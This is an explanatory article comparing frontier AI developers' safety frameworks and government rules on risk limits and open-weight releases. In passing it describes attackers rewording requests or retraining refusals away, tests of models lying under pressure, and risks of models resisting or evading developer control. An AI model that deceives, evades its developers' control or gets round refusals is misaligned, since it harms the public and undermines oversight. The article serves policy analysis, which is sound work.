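The tiers also shift whenever another company releases a better model, which makes them prone to risk creep. Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that equals the best closed models at hacking, but the company can't show a safety margin. The model is in L3, so its weights stay private. Six months later the closed models have improved, and DeepSeek's model falls into L2. If someone then publishes stronger weights, DeepSeek's model falls into L1, and the company may release it even though nobody has shown that it is below the red lines.

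The policy might have made little difference to DeepSeek's own recent releases. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which trailed the best open-weight models in Concordia AI's tests of dangerous capabilities, would probably have been in L1.

The tests without filters are also less demanding than they sound. No published account of the policy describes retraining the model the way a skilled attacker would, which OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

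DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its analysis of safety margins, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*. DeepSeek's model cards will state which risks it assessed, summarise the results and explain why it decided to release the model. For an L3 model, outsiders would therefore learn that DeepSeek had found a margin, but perhaps not how large it was or how the company had measured it. 程 considers measuring this margin one of the policy's main practical tests.

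It isn't clear whether the policy still stands in its published form. On 4 December, the news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. Its article relies on copies that other people had saved and gives no reason for the removal. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, published a day later, treats the policy as current and doesn't mention the removal. DeepSeek may simply be correcting the text, but outsiders can't be sure which rules it intends to follow until it posts a version again.

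### Meta's new framework

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, prescribed "Do not release" for a high-risk model and "Stop" for a critical-risk model. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the first in April 2026, changed these responses to "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". Meta called the new version "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

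Meta's new framework is stricter in some ways. The main test in the old one was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which is hard to meet when an attacker also needs money, materials and accomplices. The new test is whether the model could "substantially contribute", meaning be a material factor, so more models should cross the threshold. Meta also added loss of control to the risks it covers, named the executives responsible for decisions, and promised a public report on each frontier release.

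Meta's policy is looser about models that have already crossed the threshold. Meta may release a high-risk model once safeguards have reduced its risk to "moderate or lower". Good filters and monitoring can achieve this for a hosted model. For published weights, the rule should be almost as strict as a ban if Meta applies it honestly, because someone who can retrain the model can remove most safeguards.

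Under Meta's testing rules, evaluators of a hosted model imitate an attacker who sends requests through an API and tries to get past the safeguards. For an open-weight model, they also consider an attacker who continues the training. Meta commits to training the model in dangerous subjects itself before releasing the weights, to estimate the most dangerous capabilities anyone could get out of it. A host that lets customers fine-tune its model has to pass the same test.

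In its framework, Meta starts from a set of catastrophes and works out scenarios that could lead to each. It then identifies the abilities an attacker would need from the AI and chooses tests for them. This is close to the procedure for deriving thresholds from a limit, except that Meta does not estimate how often each scenario would happen. It also puts no figures on the catastrophes, describing them in terms such as "large-scale casualties" and "significant financial loss". Meta allows further development of a critical-risk model only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which it does not define.

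The tests do have numerical thresholds. In cybersecurity, evaluators begin with simple exercises that each involve one target and few defences. A model counts as moderate or lower risk if, given ten attempts at each exercise, it solves fewer than 75% of them in every category. Allowing ten attempts makes this a fairly cautious filter, because if each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a model would need only about a 13% chance per attempt to reach 75% (1 − 0.87¹⁰ is roughly 0.75).

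A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally high-risk, and Meta won't release it in that form until harder tests are finished. Results that would confirm the rating include breaking into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, or exploiting a critical flaw in widely used software. Meta assesses each form of release separately against the same threshold. Before assessing a model for open-weight release, Meta fine-tunes it, which makes it more dangerous, so the same model could pass as a hosted service and fail as an open-weight one.

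For biology, Meta gives an illustrative standard based on BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone make a biological weapon. A model above the moderate level must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under each of a range of typical attacks. A model could therefore meet the standard even if an attacker got unsafe answers to 60% of the questions. Because the standard measures refusals, which retraining can remove, Meta would learn little from it about an open-weight model unless evaluators applied it to a version they had already tried to corrupt.

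One strength of the framework is its fixed baseline. Meta includes a catastrophe only if people couldn't cause it with existing tools and without general-purpose AI, and its cyber scenarios compare the cost of an attack with what would be feasible without frontier AI. A rival's release therefore doesn't make Meta's next model look safer by this measure, whereas it can under DeepSeek's tiers. Meta also tests comparable models and publishes the results, but it uses them to anticipate risks and give context.

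Meta's April framework gives the final decision to its chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk, who both work for the company that wants to release the model. In August, Mark Zuckerberg promised more outside control. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases meet them. If the board can also refuse to loosen a criterion just before a launch, its oversight would be a stronger check than anything in the framework.

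Meta's 2026 releases show how the policy works in practice. In April, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the company's safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to "acceptable levels for release in Meta AI", its own hosted service. Meta declined to publish the weights, citing safety concerns, and later pledged to open a version of the model, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. That version, the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, came out on 15 October, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced that anyone could download it. Meta has kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

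Meta treats hosting and publication as separate decisions, but it does not define "acceptable levels" for either. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the risk of publishing Muse Spark fell between April and October or Meta became willing to accept more risk.

### OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI comes closest to specifying one part of a risk limit, the severity of harm. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to such harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it could create new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't say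 what probability of harm would be low enough.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has the opposite combination, with precise test scores and no limit behind them. Its August 2025 policy requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. On MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, the model must be dishonest less than half of the time.

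These thresholds are easy to check, but it is hard to know what level of risk they allow. If a model answered 5% of restricted requests, and each rewording had an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 20 wordings would have a 64% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). The refusal rate also doesn't measure whether that answer would help anyone kill people. The threshold is even less informative about published weights, since attackers can train the refusals away.

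Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. The September 2025 version added a level for harmful manipulation and expanded the treatment of models that might resist human control. Before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Like Meta, it doesn't quantify acceptable risk. Much of the framework covers protecting weights from theft, which is useful for closed models but provides no rule for deciding when to publish weights.

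Anthropic used to have the firmest commitment of the four. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to pause if a model crossed a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026 the company removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

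That argument may be correct about the effect on total risk, but it makes the policy harder to enforce. A company that will pause only if its competitors do can nearly always find a competitor that hasn't. Developers still pause voluntarily. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, and that OpenAI interrupted the training of an internal model to meet its safety standards. Both companies chose when to pause and can choose when to resume.

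### What happens when a rival releases first

Several policies let a company relax its safeguards after a competitor releases a dangerous model. OpenAI's clause, the most detailed, lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk in the world has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

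Anthropic's policy contained a similar clause before the February revision, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind's adoption of some protections depends on whether other companies adopt them, because one company's precautions achieve much less if no other company takes any.

DeepSeek's tiers have the same effect as these clauses, but they work automatically. When a competitor publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's next model can drop from L2 to L1, where it no longer needs the red-line analysis or the committee's approval. DeepSeek doesn't have to announce the change. OpenAI's conditions would improve this system considerably, especially the requirement to check that the total risk won't rise.

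Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release are more dangerous for published weights than for hosted models. If the rival's model turns out to be less capable than people had thought, the developer can restore the safeguards on a hosted model but can't take back weights it has published.

### Why companies avoid a numerical limit

Developers that set no limit usually cite the state of the science. Meta calls the evaluation of AI models "nascent" and uses no fixed set of tests because it expects the right tests to change as models improve. It also calls quantifying risks and benefits an imperfect science and notes that experts disagree widely about how AI will develop. A limit that nobody can measure against might seem more precise than it is.

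These are good reasons for wide safety margins and frequent revision. They don't fully explain why companies set no limit, since Meta has published thresholds of 75%, 80% and 40% for its tests despite the same uncertainty.

Companies may have other reasons for not stating a limit that they are less likely to publicise. "We accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a disaster that kills thousands" would make a damaging headline, and lawyers would quote it in court after a disaster. A competitor with no stated limit might be taking a larger risk but would face neither problem. A regulator could remove this disadvantage by requiring every developer to state a limit in the same form.

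*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an independent assessment published by SaferAI researchers in December 2025, found that companies almost universally failed to define a quantitative risk tolerance, one of the most serious gaps it identified. It scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and governs that process. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

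The scores partly reflect SaferAI's long-standing support for numerical limits, so a company that rejects such limits on principle will score badly. The study also graded companies' written policies, not how well they followed them, and it came out before Meta's and Anthropic's 2026 revisions and DeepSeek's policy. But its finding about risk tolerance also fits the later documents.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants stricter control of AI, grades companies on their conduct as well as their policies. The highest grade in its December 2025 index was a C+. A high grade wouldn't show that a company had set a sound limit, because the index also covers matters such as information sharing and the harms that current models cause.

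### What governments have asked for

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless they adequately reduced it. Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were among them, but DeepSeek was not. The companies could base their thresholds on capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use a model, as long as it was possible to tell when a model had crossed one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below the threshold.

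The Seoul commitments are voluntary and set no numerical risk limit, but they provide a standard for judging later changes to developers' policies. Meta's 2026 framework, as written, is compatible with them because it still makes release conditional on reducing the risk. Anthropic's removal of its unilateral pause is harder to reconcile with the commitments because they made no exception for competitors' actions.

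The European Union has gone further by tying such policies to law. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and a code of practice published in July 2025 offers one way to comply. Signatories must explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their models haven't reached, and keep a safety margin in case their tests are wrong or their safeguards fail. If the risk isn't acceptable, they must not release the model.

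This comes closer than any of the company policies to requiring a complete procedure, but the developer still chooses the tiers and the size of the margin. The code also doesn't require a developer to protect a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can already download, so each stronger open-weight release exempts more models.

The AI Act exempts open-weight developers from some duties, mainly those on documentation. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover frontier models. The developer of a free model with systemic risk therefore has the same duty to control that risk as the developer of a paid one.

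Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, the Commission's powers over open-weight models are most useful before release. Signing the code is optional, and Meta refused to sign in July 2025, but a company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

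California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of several dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for such risks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it.

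The thresholds for harm in SB 53 are far lower than OpenAI's. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion of damage would be a catastrophe under the California law but well below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company could therefore meet its own standard for preventing severe harm while leaving a risk that it is expected to address under the law.

The figures in SB 53 define how bad an incident must be, but the law uses the word "material" instead of giving a probability. A 1 in 100 chance per year might be material and a 1 in 10 million chance might not, but the law leaves the cases in between to the developer and, eventually, the courts. It also doesn't forbid releasing a model that exceeds any particular level of risk.

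California's law sets a better baseline for judging a model's risk than the European code does. It excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, but only if the other source isn't an AI model, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same one. The law also counts letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it, so it covers published weights.

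The US government has mostly encouraged open weights. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer and calls for a supportive environment for open models. The plan also calls for government experts to test frontier models for national security risks. These tests could inform release decisions, but the plan doesn't specify a result that should stop a release.

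China has also supported open models, but its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, warns that flaws in an open-source model can spread to systems built on it. The framework is guidance and sets no limit on risk. Chinese companies have begun to add their own restrictions. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent, like DeepSeek, have announced measures for their most advanced models, and that Alibaba and Tencent's measures reduce the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks before the weights are published. This is one of the few precautions that a user can't simply switch off, though further training may restore some of the lost ability.
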